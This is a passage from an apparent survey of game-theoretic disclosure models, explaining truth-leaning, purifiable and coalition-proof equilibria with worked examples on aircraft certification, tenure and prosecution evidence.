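If more evidence always means at least as high a chance that the design is good, an equilibrium satisfying both conditions always exists, and everyone tells the whole truth in it. Jiang proves that for every other evidence structure, there is a whole range of receiver payoffs for which no such equilibrium exists. In the aircraft example, this happens whenever the loss from approving a bad design is between 1 and 3. If the loss is below 1, the FAA approves after silence even when manufacturers hide everything, and if it is above 3,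 the FAA rejects even when they hide nothing.

### Keeping the bonus for the truth

No equilibrium in the aircraft example satisfies the two working conditions, but Hart and colleagues' original definition, the limit of games in which the bonus and minimum probability shrink to zero, still selects an equilibrium. Jiang therefore reserves "truth-leaning" for equilibria that satisfy the two conditions and calls the limits "weakly truth-leaning".

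Other papers use "truth-leaning" in both senses. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) defines it by the two conditions, and finds that face-value beliefs can conflict with the refinements it proposes for its own model. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) uses the vanishing bonus in a model where consumers disclose information. In that model, the bonus ensures that the two sides' payoffs add up to the largest possible total, but almost any division of that total remains possible as long as each side gets a certain minimum.

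To find the weakly truth-leaning equilibrium of the aircraft example, suppose the manufacturer gets a bonus of 0.01 for showing bad evidence and must show it at least 1% of the time.

- If the FAA's belief after silence were above 2/3, it would approve for certain. Manufacturers would give up the bonus and hide bad evidence as often as they could, which would bring the belief down to about 1/2.
- If the belief were below 2/3, the FAA would reject for certain. Manufacturers would show their evidence to collect the bonus, which would bring the belief up to 3/4.

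The belief must therefore be exactly 2/3, which means manufacturers hide a quarter of their bad evidence. They will do this only if hiding it is worth as much as the bonus, so the FAA must approve 1% of designs after silence. As the bonus shrinks to zero, so does the approval rate, but *p* stays at 1/4. Manufacturers thus reveal three-quarters of their bad evidence, the most they reveal in any equilibrium of the original game.

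A weakly truth-leaning equilibrium always exists and is always a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The existence proof is much like Hart and colleagues', except that the receiver may have to mix between two actions when she is indifferent.

### Adding doubt about the receiver

The FAA has no obvious reason to approve exactly 1% of designs when it is indifferent between approving and rejecting them. The same puzzle arises in every equilibrium where a player mixes between actions, because he has no reason of his own to choose the proportions that keep the other players indifferent.

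Harsanyi's (1973) *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* offered a solution known as purification. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only he knows. He then almost always has a single best action, which he takes, but his choice looks random to players who can't see his reasons. As the variations shrink, the frequency of each action approaches its probability in the mixed equilibrium.

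Jiang uses this idea to choose among equilibria. A manufacturer rarely knows exactly how strict the regulator will be, just as a prosecutor doesn't know exactly how much proof a jury will want. Jiang therefore adds a small shock to the FAA's payoff from approval, which only the FAA can see. If the shock is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, the FAA approves with probability

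Φ((3μ − 2)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose *s* is 0.25 and manufacturers hide all their bad evidence, so that the FAA's belief after silence is 1/2. The FAA then approves with probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. If it saw bad evidence, the chance of approval would be practically zero, so a manufacturer with bad evidence strictly prefers to hide it. This holds for every *p* and every size of shock, because the FAA always thinks better of a silent manufacturer than of one with bad evidence.

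The shock removes the tie, so the two conditions no longer conflict. The whole truth is no longer among the manufacturer's best messages, so the first condition doesn't apply, and the FAA can take bad evidence at face value. As the shock shrinks, the chance of approval falls to zero, but manufacturers still hide everything. The limit is the equilibrium with *p* = 1, which Jiang calls a purifiable truthful equilibrium. In general, such an equilibrium is a limit of truth-leaning equilibria in games where the receiver's payoffs include a small private shock.

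### Results beyond the example

Jiang's theorems cover games with two states, good and bad, and any finite number of receiver actions. The receiver's payoff in the good state minus her payoff in the bad state must rise strictly with the action, so that she takes higher actions when she is more confident that the state is good.

With a private shock, the average action rises strictly with the receiver's belief, so the sender is in the same position as if the action were chosen from a continuous scale. Jiang had already characterised truth-leaning equilibrium for such receivers in the paper on large evidence spaces. The receiver's equilibrium beliefs depend only on the evidence structure and the probabilities, not on how steeply the reward rises.

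Purifiable truthful equilibria are therefore simple to describe. We can work out the beliefs as if the receiver's reward were the probability that the state is good, then apply her actual decision rule to them. If two messages lead to the same belief, she must treat them the same way, even when she is indifferent between actions.

In a yes-or-no version of the first example, the dean decides whether to give the professor tenure, and 90, 60 and 30 are now the percentage chances that he will be a success. With a continuous scale, the professor with bad evidence hides it, and the dean puts his chance of success at 90% after good evidence, 50% after silence and 30% after bad evidence. The table gives the outcomes for three standards she might apply. The last three columns show what the professor with bad evidence does.

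| Chance of success the dean requires | Does a silent professor get tenure? | Both conditions | Weakly truth-leaning | Purifiable truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | hides it | hides it | hides it |
| 55% | no | no such equilibrium | hides it 40% of the time | hides it |
| 70% | no | shows it | shows it | hides it |

At 55%, the professor is in a position like the manufacturer's. The dean would give tenure to a silent professor if nobody hid bad evidence, but not if everyone did. At 70%, a professor without good evidence has no chance of tenure, whatever the others do. Jiang gives a similar variant of the aircraft example, in which good designs also produce bad evidence half the time. The FAA then rejects every design. Manufacturers show their bad evidence in the truth-leaning and weakly truth-leaning equilibria but hide it in the purifiable one.

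A purifiable truthful equilibrium always exists and is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In almost all games, it satisfies the two original conditions if and only if it is weakly truth-leaning. It satisfies them at the 40% standard.

Jiang also proves that purifiable truthful equilibria are receiver-optimal and give the receiver as much as the best binding promise without lotteries. The proof applies Hart and colleagues' theorem to the games with shocks, where no such promise gives the receiver more than the truth-leaning equilibrium does. This remains true as the shocks shrink.

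Receiver-optimality can't choose among the equilibria of the aircraft example, because the FAA gets 0 in all of them. It can in a variant where two-thirds of good designs produce conclusive good evidence and the FAA approves a design if the chance that it is good is at least 1/3. In one group of equilibria, the FAA approves every design, and manufacturers with good evidence hide it at least a quarter of the time, since they can get approval without it. In the purifiable truthful equilibrium, they always show it, and the FAA approves only designs with that evidence. If approving a good design gains the FAA 1 and approving a bad one loses it 0.5, the FAA gets 1/3 in the truthful equilibrium, compared with 1/4 from approving everything. The bonus also rules out universal approval, because manufacturers with good evidence would show it to collect the bonus, and the FAA would then reject designs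 without it.

With more than two actions, a promised lottery can still do better than any equilibrium, as in the grant example. Suppose the FAA can also certify a design for use at the operator's own risk. Own-risk certification is worth 1/2 to the manufacturer, and it gives the FAA 0.1 if the design is good and −0.1 if it is bad. The FAA's expected payoff is 0 in every equilibrium. The FAA could raise it to 0.05 by promising own-risk certification for bad evidence and a coin toss between approval and rejection for silence.

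### Choosing between the repairs

A weakly truth-leaning equilibrium can depend on arbitrary details of the bonuses. In another of Jiang's variants, a bad design is equally likely to produce a software failure, a hardware failure or no evidence. If manufacturers hide software failures with probability *p*₁ and hardware failures with probability *p*₂, the FAA's belief after silence is 3/(4 + *p*₁ + *p*₂). With a bonus for the truth, this belief must again be 2/3, so *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1/2.

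Suppose the bonus for admitting a software failure is slightly smaller than the bonus for admitting a hardware failure. The FAA approves after silence just often enough to match the smaller bonus. Manufacturers with hardware failures then always admit them, while those with software failures hide them half the time. If the hardware bonus is smaller, the roles are reversed. If the bonuses are equal, the probabilities of hiding each kind of failure can take any values that add up to 1/2. If the order of the bonuses keeps changing as they shrink, behaviour may never converge. Hart and colleagues' definition does not restrict the relative sizes of the bonuses. If a private shock to the FAA's payoff replaces the bonuses, manufacturers hide both kinds of failure.

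This objection concerns only what manufacturers reveal, since the FAA rejects every design in all of these equilibria. Still, the order of the bonuses affects which types tell the truth when the decision is yes-or-no, but not when it is on a continuous scale.

Purifiable truthful equilibria can also depend on the shape of the shocks, but in almost all games every sequence of vanishing shocks leads to the same decisions. An exception occurs when the FAA's loss from a bad approval is exactly 1. The FAA is then indifferent after silence when everyone hides bad evidence, so it may approve with any probability, depending on the shape of the shocks.

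Jiang also objects that a weakly truth-leaning equilibrium may not be trembling-hand perfect. Suppose showing bad evidence leads to automatic rejection, so the FAA decides only after silence. If the FAA sometimes approves by mistake, hiding bad evidence is strictly better than showing it, so hiding only a quarter of it is not a best reply.

One repair relies on a very small bonus and the other on a very small doubt, and the choice between them depends on which is smaller. Jiang applies both to the aircraft example. When the minimum probability of telling the truth is negligible, manufacturers hide everything if the bonus is smaller than the chance of approval when everyone hides. Otherwise they reveal some of their bad evidence.

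With a standard deviation of 0.25, that chance is 2.3%. If certification were worth $10 billion, a manufacturer would reveal nothing unless it valued honesty at more than about $230 million. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about three in ten million, and the threshold is only about $2,900. If manufacturers in this second case valued honesty at 1% of the value of an approval, they would hide their bad evidence about 55% of the time, which is between the predictions of the two repairs.

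Each repair preserves a different version of the original idea. If senders prefer honesty only when rewards are exactly equal, any doubt about the receiver outweighs that preference, and the purifiable equilibrium is the natural prediction. If senders place a small but real value on honesty and know the receiver's standard almost exactly, the weakly truth-leaning equilibrium is more convincing.

Hart and colleagues' treatment of kinked payoffs partly supports the purifiable equilibrium. For those cases they weaken the first condition, so that a type must tell the whole truth in a tie only if some type uses that message. In the aircraft example, the weaker condition leaves only the equilibrium in which manufacturers hide everything. But at the dean's 70% standard, it allows the professor with bad evidence to show or hide it.

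The purifiable equilibrium fits the original idea least well in the 70% case. The professor is almost certain to be denied tenure, yet he hides his rejection letter because there is a tiny chance that the dean is more lenient than he thinks. If he followed Twain's advice to tell the truth when in doubt, he would show it.

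## Refinements based on credible group deviations

Truth-leaning removes the uninformative equilibrium among the four types of professor by giving the whole truth a small advantage. Another family of criteria removes it without assuming anything about honesty. Suppose nobody shows any evidence and everyone earns 60. The good and mixed professors could tell the dean that everyone with an acceptance letter will show only that letter. If she believed this, she would pay anyone who showed it 90, the average value of the two types. She has good reason to believe it, because both types prefer 90 to 60 and nobody else has an acceptance letter.

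These criteria treat an equilibrium as suspect if some group of types could announce a joint deviation that every member of the group, and no other type, is able and willing to join. The newest criterion, coalition-proofness, supports the same outcome as truth-leaning in evidence games, but in other disclosure games it can favour the sender at the receiver's expense.

### Announcements with one message or several

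In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) introduced a test of this kind for cheap talk. A neologism is a message that nobody sends in equilibrium but that everyone understands, such as "my type is in the set *S*". Suppose the receiver believes it and keeps the original odds among the types in *S*. The neologism is credible if every type in *S* would then do better than in equilibrium and no other type would. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism is credible.

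Ordinary refinements cannot rule out any equilibrium outcome in cheap talk. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, explain that every such outcome has an equilibrium that uses all the messages, so there are no off-path beliefs to restrict. Farrell assumes instead that some message is always unused and that its literal meaning is clear. Laboratory evidence gives this assumption some support. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

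Grossman and Perry (1986), in *Perfect Sequential Equilibrium*, propose a closely related test for unexpected actions. The test requires no announcement, because the receiver works out which set of types would gain from the action if she attributed it to them.

In a disclosure game, evidence conveys some of the information that words would otherwise have to convey, since only someone who was accepted can send an acceptance letter. *Verifiable disclosure* (Cianciaruso and Bertomeu, 2017) adapts the two tests to this setting. Its criterion requires an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and no group could gain by switching to a single unused message that identifies the group.

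Tests that consider one message at a time are sometimes too weak. In the earlier example with types worth 0, 3, 10 and 11, everyone earns 6 by staying silent, and showing either document would earn less than 6 if every type that has it showed it. The silent equilibrium therefore passes any such test.

*Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990) proposes announcement-proofness, which lets a group spread itself over several new messages. Here the three types with documents could announce that they will show them as they do in the truth-leaning equilibrium. All three would gain, since each would then earn 7. The type worth 3 would like to join but has no document to show.

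Matthews and colleagues offer strong, ordinary and weak versions of their criterion and present them as nested. Conlon (1997) later showed in *Coordination and weak announcement proofness* that the weak version is not always weaker than the ordinary one.

### Equilibria as ordered groups

Gieczewski and Titova allow even more deviations. Their groups can mix over several messages and reuse messages already sent in equilibrium. They assume that the sender's type affects his payoff only through the receiver's beliefs, but they allow evidence of any structure.

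They define a coalition as a set of types with a joint strategy and a payoff, subject to two conditions:

- No other type under consideration can send any of the messages that the strategy uses.
- Each of these messages earns the same payoff when the receiver knows the strategy and applies Bayes' rule to the members.

A coalition blocks an equilibrium if it can form among the types whose equilibrium payoff is lower than the coalition's. The coalition excludes types that already earn at least as much, even if they could produce the same evidence, because they would gain nothing by joining. A coalition-proof equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that no coalition blocks.

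Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an ordered list of coalitions. Each coalition is a group of types with the same equilibrium payoff, and the groups are listed from highest payoff to lowest. No type in a lower group can produce the evidence that a higher group uses, because any type that could would do so and get a higher payoff. So the first group is a coalition in the whole game, the second is a coalition among the remaining types, and so on.

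Conversely, any ordered list of coalitions with payoffs that never rise from one coalition to the next is an equilibrium if every type gets at least its sceptical payoff. This is the most a type can secure if the receiver reads every message as unfavourably as the evidence allows. For all four types of professor it is 49.5, the lowest salary a silent professor can receive.

In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) had already found a similar structure for senders who can present any combination of their evidence and add cheap talk. In one example, half of job applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. Skilled applicants have a degree, but it doesn't show their subject. Any applicant values a job in finance at 2, a job in accounting at 1 and a rejection at 0. The firm gains 1 if it puts a skilled applicant in the right department and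 loses 2 if it hires an unskilled applicant or puts a skilled one in the wrong department.

The degree separates skilled applicants from unskilled ones, and cheap talk partly separates skilled analysts from skilled accountants. In the applicants' best equilibrium, analysts show the degree and ask for finance, while accountants show it and ask for each department half the time. Two-thirds of those who ask for finance are then analysts, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. It hires half of them, so both requests are worth 1. Wu shows that skilled applicants can also earn any amount between 0 and 1 in equilibrium. Coalition-proofness selects 1, because a skilled group that earned less could announce the better plan.

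### Removing the best-paid group first

Gieczewski and Titova prove that a procedure they call greedy yields exactly the coalition-proof equilibria. The procedure finds the coalition with the highest payoff among all the types and removes it, then repeats this among the remaining types until none are left. At each step, the coalition's payoff must be no higher than the previous coalition's and no lower than any remaining type's sceptical payoff.

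The table applies it to the four types of professor. It lists what each message would earn if everyone who could send it did so.

| What the group shows | Who can show it | Salary in the first step | Salary in the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance letter alone | good, mixed | 90 | – |
| Both letters | mixed | 42 | – |
| Rejection letter alone | mixed, bad | 32 | 30 |
| Nothing | all four | 60 | 50 |

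Groups that use several messages at once do no better here. The procedure first removes the good and mixed professors, who earn 90. That leaves the professor with bad evidence as the only one with a rejection letter. Showing it would earn him 30, so he and the professor with no evidence form the last group and earn 50. The good professor would like to form his own group and earn 102, but he can't, because the mixed professor can show the same letter.

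Suppose a better coalition could form at some step and earns no more than the group before it. Its members would all be among the remaining types and all would gain, so it would block the equilibrium. Choosing the highest payoff at each step leaves no such coalition.

### Why truth-leaning outcomes survive

Gieczewski and Titova prove by contradiction that truth-leaning equilibria of evidence games are coalition-proof. Suppose a coalition could block such an equilibrium by earning some payoff *w*, more than any member earns in it. By betweenness, *w* must be the best reward for the coalition as a whole, however its members divide themselves among messages.

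If a member of the coalition tells the whole truth in the truth-leaning equilibrium, everyone who imitates him must also belong to the coalition, since they can send whatever he can and earn the same reward. He and his imitators currently share the best reward for their pool, which is below *w*. Any other member hides something, so his value is below both his current reward and *w*. The coalition thus consists entirely of parts whose best rewards are below *w*, so by betweenness the best reward for the whole coalition is also below *w*, which is a contradiction.

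In generic evidence games, the truth-leaning and coalition-proof equilibria also have the same groups and payoffs. A game is generic if no two sets of types have the same pooled value. The professor example isn't generic, because the professor with no evidence is worth 60 and the pooled value of all four types is also 60. The greedy procedure still gives a single answer in that example.

Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, reaches a parallel result for senders who choose which observations from a dataset to show. Only the truth-leaning outcome survives a version of announcement-proofness that Gao calls inclusive. An inclusive announcement must count every type that could join without being worse off, including indifferent types. The ordinary version lets an announcement leave out indifferent types, and Gao notes that an announcement-proof equilibrium may then not exist.

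A small example shows why indifferent types matter. Suppose three types are equally likely. One has no documents and is worth 30, another has one document and is worth 70, and the last has that document and a second one and is worth 30. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, the type with two documents shows only the first, so it and the type worth 70 both earn 50. The type with no documents earns 30.

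The types with one document and with none could announce that they will both show nothing, which would earn each of them (70 + 30)/2 = 50. The type with no documents gains, and the other loses nothing. The type with two documents is indifferent, so the ordinary version lets the announcement exclude it. But once the type with one document, which is worth 70, stops showing it, showing one document would earn only 30, and the type with two documents would want to show nothing too.

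Gao's version counts all three types from the start. Their average value is about 43, so the announcement fails. Coalition-proofness also rejects the announcement, but for the opposite reason. Only types that strictly gain can take part, and the type with no documents can earn only 30 by itself.

### Where the sender's and receiver's interests conflict

In an evidence game, the group deviations that rule out bad equilibria also help the receiver. Gieczewski and Titova show that these deviations may not help the receiver when betweenness fails.

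In their example, a centrist incumbent learns whether conditions call for a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, with each equally likely. He can reveal this or say nothing, and he cares only about being re-elected. The voter's payoff is 1 from the challenger who suits conditions, 0 from the other challenger and 0.9 from the incumbent. If she learns nothing, she re-elects him, since picking a challenger blindly would give her an expected payoff of 0.5.

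The voter does best, with a payoff of 1, if the incumbent always reveals what he knows. This is an equilibrium if she responds to silence by assigning one side a probability of at least 90% and electing that side's challenger. The incumbent loses whatever he does, so he may as well reveal the truth.

But the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet in both cases. He could announce that he will stay silent whichever challenger the conditions favour, so the voter would learn nothing from his silence. If she believed him, she would re-elect him, and both types would gain. Coalition-proofness therefore selects silence. Nothing in the game explains why the voter should read silence as favouring one side, or how the incumbent would know which side she had in mind.

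The freedom to reuse messages matters in this example. In another equilibrium, the incumbent reveals that conditions favour the left but says nothing when they favour the right. Silence then shows that conditions favour the right, and he again always loses. A coalition of both types can give silence a new meaning, but a test confined to unused messages rules this out because silence is already in use.

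Truth-leaning doesn't select between full revelation and universal silence. Silence isn't the whole truth for any type, so face-value beliefs don't apply to it. With a tiny bonus for revealing the truth, full revelation is still an equilibrium if the voter is suspicious of silence, and universal silence is still one because re-election is worth far more than the bonus.

The value of commitment also depends on the selection criterion. A voter who promised to elect the left-wing challenger if the incumbent stayed silent would give the incumbent no reason to hide anything. That promise could raise her payoff from 0.9 to 1 if she would otherwise face the coalition-proof equilibrium, but it would not raise it if she could already count on her best equilibrium.

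It would be natural to conclude that coalition-proofness simply favours the sender. Another of Gieczewski and Titova's examples shows otherwise. A sender has high or low quality and also a second characteristic, A or B, and all four combinations are equally likely. He can prove any true statement about his type. The receiver's response, which is also his payoff, is

√Pr(high) − 8(Pr(A) − 0.5)².

He therefore wants to prove high quality, but revealing anything about the second characteristic hurts him.

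In the equilibrium that is best for the average sender, everyone says nothing and each type gets √0.5, or about 0.71. This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because the receiver attributes a proof of high quality mostly to one type, say the one with characteristic A. The sender would therefore lose too much privacy for the proof to be worth giving. But both high-quality types could announce that they will prove their quality and nothing more. The receiver would then learn nothing about A or B, and each of them would earn 1.

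That leaves the low-quality types, who stay together and earn 0. The average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.5, although every deviation benefited the types that made it. A sender who could choose before learning his type would prefer all types to stay silent, but he already knows his quality when he sends a message. Full revelation also fails the test and would be worse for all four types, giving −1 to high-quality types and −2 to low-quality types.

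In pure cheap talk, no group has evidence that would let it exclude the others, so coalition-proofness selects the best equilibrium for the sender. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) had characterised the value of that equilibrium in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*.

Yes-or-no decisions again raise the question of indifferent types. In Jiang's aircraft example with conclusive good evidence, the FAA does better in the equilibrium where manufacturers show that evidence than in the one where they hide it and every design is approved. Both equilibria are coalition-proof, because manufacturers with good evidence are approved either way and can't strictly gain by helping the others.

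Applied to this game, Gao's inclusive rule would count those indifferent manufacturers as participants. All the manufacturers could then credibly announce that they will show nothing, which would break the equilibrium that is better for the FAA. So the two criteria can disagree when the receiver has only two options, even though both support truth-leaning when rewards lie on a continuous scale.

### What happens after the deviation

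An old objection to such refinements, which economists attribute to Joseph Stiglitz, is that a deviation changes the meaning of the messages the deviators give up. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) illustrates this objection with Spence's model of education.

Suppose 10% of workers have productivity 1 and the rest have productivity 2. If nobody gets schooling, everyone earns 1.9. Now suppose one worker gets 0.15 units of schooling. At a wage of 2, this would leave him with 1.925 if his productivity is 2 but only 1.85 if it is 1, so the intuitive criterion requires employers to conclude that his productivity is 2.

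But if all the more productive workers reason this way, only the less productive ones will go without schooling, and their wage will fall to 1. They would then prefer to get 0.15 units of schooling too, so schooling would no longer show that a worker's productivity is 2. The criterion changes what employers infer from schooling but not what they infer from a lack of it. Zeng notes that the objection also applies to Grossman and Perry's test.

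Hard evidence stops this chain of reasoning. When the good and mixed professors start showing the acceptance letter, the payoff from silence falls from 60 to 50. The remaining professors would like to follow but don't have the letter. The same is true of any coalition that blocks an equilibrium in Gieczewski and Titova's sense. Types that earned less and stay behind lack the evidence they would need to join. Types that earned at least as much lose none of their partners, so their payoffs don't change.

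A different problem remains, which is that the deviators themselves may want to go back. Gieczewski and Titova give an example with three equally likely types. Type 2 can send only message *a*, type 3 can send only message *b*, and type 1 can send either. Their payoffs depend on what type 1 does:

| What type 1 does | Payoff from *a* | Payoff from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends *b* | 0 | 0.4 |
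| Always sends *a* | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Type 1 prefers *b* in both cases, and also if it mixes. In the only equilibrium, type 1 sends *b*, so types 1 and 3 earn 0.4 and type 2 earns 0. Types 1 and 2 can block this equilibrium by announcing that they will both send *a*, which would earn them 0.5 each, so no coalition-proof equilibrium exists.

The announcement looks much less convincing once we consider what would happen next. If type 1 moved to *a*, only type 3 would still send *b*, so *b* would earn 0.9 and type 1 would want to return to it at once. The deviation counts as credible because the definition compares 0.5 with the 0.4 that type 1 earned before, not with the 0.9 that *b* would earn afterwards.

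This can't happen to the coalition with the highest payoff in an evidence game with smooth payoffs. Removing that coalition never leaves behind a group that could earn more, since adding such a group would have raised the coalition's payoff. In the three-type example, types 1 and 2 earn 0.5 together but would earn −0.1 and 0 if the receiver could identify them, a gain that betweenness rules out.

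### When coalition-proof equilibria exist

These criteria can rule out every equilibrium, and Farrell acknowledged in his original paper that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. In Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, an expert wants the listener to take a somewhat higher action than the listener would choose. Chen and colleagues report that in the leading example of that model, neologism-proofness and announcement-proofness each eliminate every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

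"Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria" proposes a more modest test, which requires only that the lowest type not prefer to reveal itself. Some equilibrium always passes. The paper justifies the test partly by adding a few honest senders and trusting receivers, or a small cost of lying, and then shrinking these to zero. This approach resembles truth-leaning, but the test rules out no equilibria when all types want the highest action.

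Gieczewski and Titova prove that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists under any of the following conditions:

- The payoff satisfies betweenness. The evidence can then have any structure, so this covers every evidence game.
- The payoff from a mixture of two beliefs is never below the lower of the two separate payoffs, and evidence is complete. Completeness means that if one message proves that the type is in *A* and another proves that it is in *B*, some message proves that it is in *A* or *B*.
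- Evidence is complete, and each piece of evidence comes with enough cheap talk. There must be at least as many interchangeable versions of each message as there are types.
- Any coalition can accept a lower payoff, down to a common minimum, without changing its members.
- There are only two types, as in the example of the incumbent.

Completeness would have simplified the earlier example with two documents. If the sender could prove that he had at least one document without showing which, the types worth 0, 10 and 11 could all send that message and earn 7, without randomising. Allowing groups to randomise makes it easier for some equilibrium to survive the refinement. Gieczewski and Titova cite a game from Cianciaruso and Bertomeu in which no equilibrium passes the single-message test but a coalition-proof equilibrium exists.

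### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, also respond to Stiglitz's objection, by letting a message acquire a new meaning only from another equilibrium, where everyone's behaviour is already consistent. Suppose nobody sends some message in the current equilibrium, but certain types send it in a rival one, and they all do at least as well there, with at least one doing better. The receiver should then read the message roughly as she would in the rival equilibrium. If her current beliefs conflict with that reading, the rival defeats the current equilibrium.

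The informative equilibrium among the professors defeats the uninformative one in this way. In the informative equilibrium, the good and mixed professors show the acceptance letter and earn 90 instead of 60, so the dean should put 20% probability on the mixed type when she sees the letter. But the uninformative equilibrium requires a probability of at least 70% on that type. It can't defeat the informative equilibrium, because its only message is silence, which the informative equilibrium also uses.

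In the three-type game where coalition-proofness fails, the only equilibrium is undefeated because it has no rival. But defeat requires an unused message, which limits the criterion in the incumbent's game. In the equilibrium where he speaks up for the left and keeps quiet for the right, silence is already in use, so the equilibrium where he always keeps quiet can't defeat it.

Zeng's criterion also compares whole equilibria but drops that restriction. The receiver considers which types would send a message in the rival equilibrium and whether those types would prefer that equilibrium. If some wouldn't, she checks whether they would change their minds one by one as the others switched to it. Both types of incumbent prefer universal silence, so she should read silence as uninformative even where it is already in use. Zeng finds that equilibria can beat one another in a cycle, so the comparison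 doesn't always produce a winner.

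## How to compute the selected outcome and what it predicts

Finding a truth-leaning equilibrium directly requires solving for strategies and beliefs together. It is easier to find the rewards alone, because by the equivalence theorem they are the rewards a receiver would choose if she could commit in advance. With quadratic loss, her choice is a standard problem in statistics.

### Fitting rewards to values

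With quadratic loss, the receiver chooses the rewards π(*t*) that minimise

Σ *p*(*t*)(π(*t*) − *v*(*t*))²

subject to π(*t*) ≥ π(*s*) whenever *t* can imitate *s*. This is a least-squares fit of rewards to values, weighted by the types' probabilities, with the rule that more evidence never earns less. Statisticians call such a fit isotonic regression. They might use it to fit a curve that must not fall as the dose of a drug rises. There is always exactly one best fit, and ordinary software can find it.

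Hart and colleagues show that the solution divides the types into groups. Each type in a group gets the group's average value, and no type can imitate a type in a group with a higher average. There are finitely many ways to divide the types, so in a small game we can check them by hand. We can also ignore any type's ability to imitate a type of equal or lower value, since doing so doesn't change the solution.

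One of their examples has three equally likely types, worth 0, 2 and 3. The type worth 0 can imitate either of the others, and they can't imitate anyone. If the type worth 0 gets *x*, the others can get at most *x*. As long as *x* is below 2, the receiver does best to give all three the same reward, and her total squared error is

*x*² + (*x* − 2)² + (*x* − 3)².

The slope of this is 2(3*x* − 5), so the best reward is 5/3. Raising *x* above 2 only makes the error larger.

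This gives the rewards but not the messages. If the type worth 0 always imitated the type worth 2, that message would earn 1 and the other would earn 3, so it would want to switch. If it always imitated the type worth 3, that message would earn 1.5 and the other would earn 2, so it would want to switch back. It therefore has to mix. If it imitates the type worth 2 with probability *a*, the two messages earn the same when

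2/(1 + *a*) = 3/(2 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 1/5. It imitates the type worth 3 the other 4/5 of the time.

We can also get these probabilities from the honest types' surpluses over the common reward, as in Shin's model. The surpluses are 1/3 and 4/3, so the type worth 0 divides its messages in the ratio 1 to 4. In larger games, several imitators may have to divide the surpluses of several honest types, and each can imitate only some of them. Hart and colleagues show in a companion paper that such a division always exists. They use an extension of Hall's marriage theorem, a result about when everyone in one group can find an acceptable partner in another.

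### Which types share a reward

Rappoport characterises the receiver-optimal outcome for any evidence structure of this kind, using a test for whether a group of types belongs together. A group passes if, for every part of it whose members can't imitate anyone in the rest, the best common reward for that part is at least as high as the best common reward for the whole group. If it were lower for some part, the receiver could reward that part slightly less and the rest slightly more, which would bring rewards closer to values without giving anyone a new reason to imitate. A division of the types is receiver-optimal exactly when every group passes this test and no type can imitate a member of a group with a higher reward.

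This leads to a procedure that starts with the worst-paid group. A set of types is closed if it includes every type its members can imitate. The worst-paid group is the closed set with the lowest best common reward. If several sets tie, we combine them. We then remove this group and repeat the search among the remaining types.

In Rappoport's example, a prosecutor investigates a crime that took place between 8 and 11 in the morning. Witness A was at the scene around 8, and witness B was there around 11. Each may say that they saw the defendant commit the crime, say that they didn't, or give no usable statement. The prosecutor can look for B only if A has made a statement. His case is strongest if exactly one witness identifies the defendant. Two identifications ruin it, because the witnesses claim to have seen the same crime hours apart.

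The seven types are equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a case without statements is worth 0.5, an identification by A alone is worth 0.6, and two identifications are worth 0. The table lists the closed sets that could be the group with the lowest reward. The last column uses a different prior, discussed below.

| Types in the set | Average value | Average value with the second prior |
|---|---|---|
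| No statements | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No statements, A identifies, both identify | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| No statements, A doesn't identify, neither identifies | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All five of these | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The second set has the lowest average, so its three types all earn 0.37. Among the remaining types, those where A doesn't identify the defendant and those where neither witness does form a group that earns 0.40. The two types with one identification and one denial earn their own values. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, a prosecutor with two identifications shows only A's with probability 7/11 and otherwise shows nothing.

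Rappoport also gives a formula for the reward of a single type:

π(*t*) = min over *L* of max over *U* of *V*(*L* ∩ *U*).

Here *L* is any closed set that contains *t*, *U* is any set that contains *t* and every type that can imitate a member of the set, and *V* is the best common reward for the types in both *L* and *U*. The maximum reflects *t*'s choice of whom to imitate, and the minimum reflects other types joining the group when they benefit, which lowers its reward. For the type worth 3 in the earlier example, if *L* contains all three types, the maximum is the larger of 1.5 and 5/3, which is 5/3. Smaller choices of *L* give 3, so the minimum is 5/3, and this is the type's reward.

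### When the receiver expects more evidence

Rappoport uses this characterisation to find out which beliefs make a receiver more sceptical. One prior *f* expects more evidence than another prior *g* if, whenever type *t* can imitate type *s*,

*f*(*t*)*g*(*s*) ≥ *f*(*s*)*g*(*t*).

In other words, the probability of each type relative to any type it can imitate rises or stays the same. The definition doesn't depend on values, so the additional evidence may be good or bad.

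The theorem is that if the receiver expects more evidence under prior *f* than under prior *g*, no type earns more under *f* than under *g*, for any strictly concave receiver payoffs. The converse also holds if both priors give every type a positive probability. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, the reward for each message is also no higher under *f*.

In the first professor example, the chances of good, no and bad evidence were 25%, 50% and 25%, and silence earned 50. Suppose the dean now thinks the professor is more likely to have evidence, and puts the chances at 30%, 40% and 30%. The salary for silence falls to (40% × 60 + 30% × 30)/70%, or about 47. It falls because she thinks a silent professor is more likely to be hiding bad evidence, not because she is more pessimistic about him overall. His average value is still 60.

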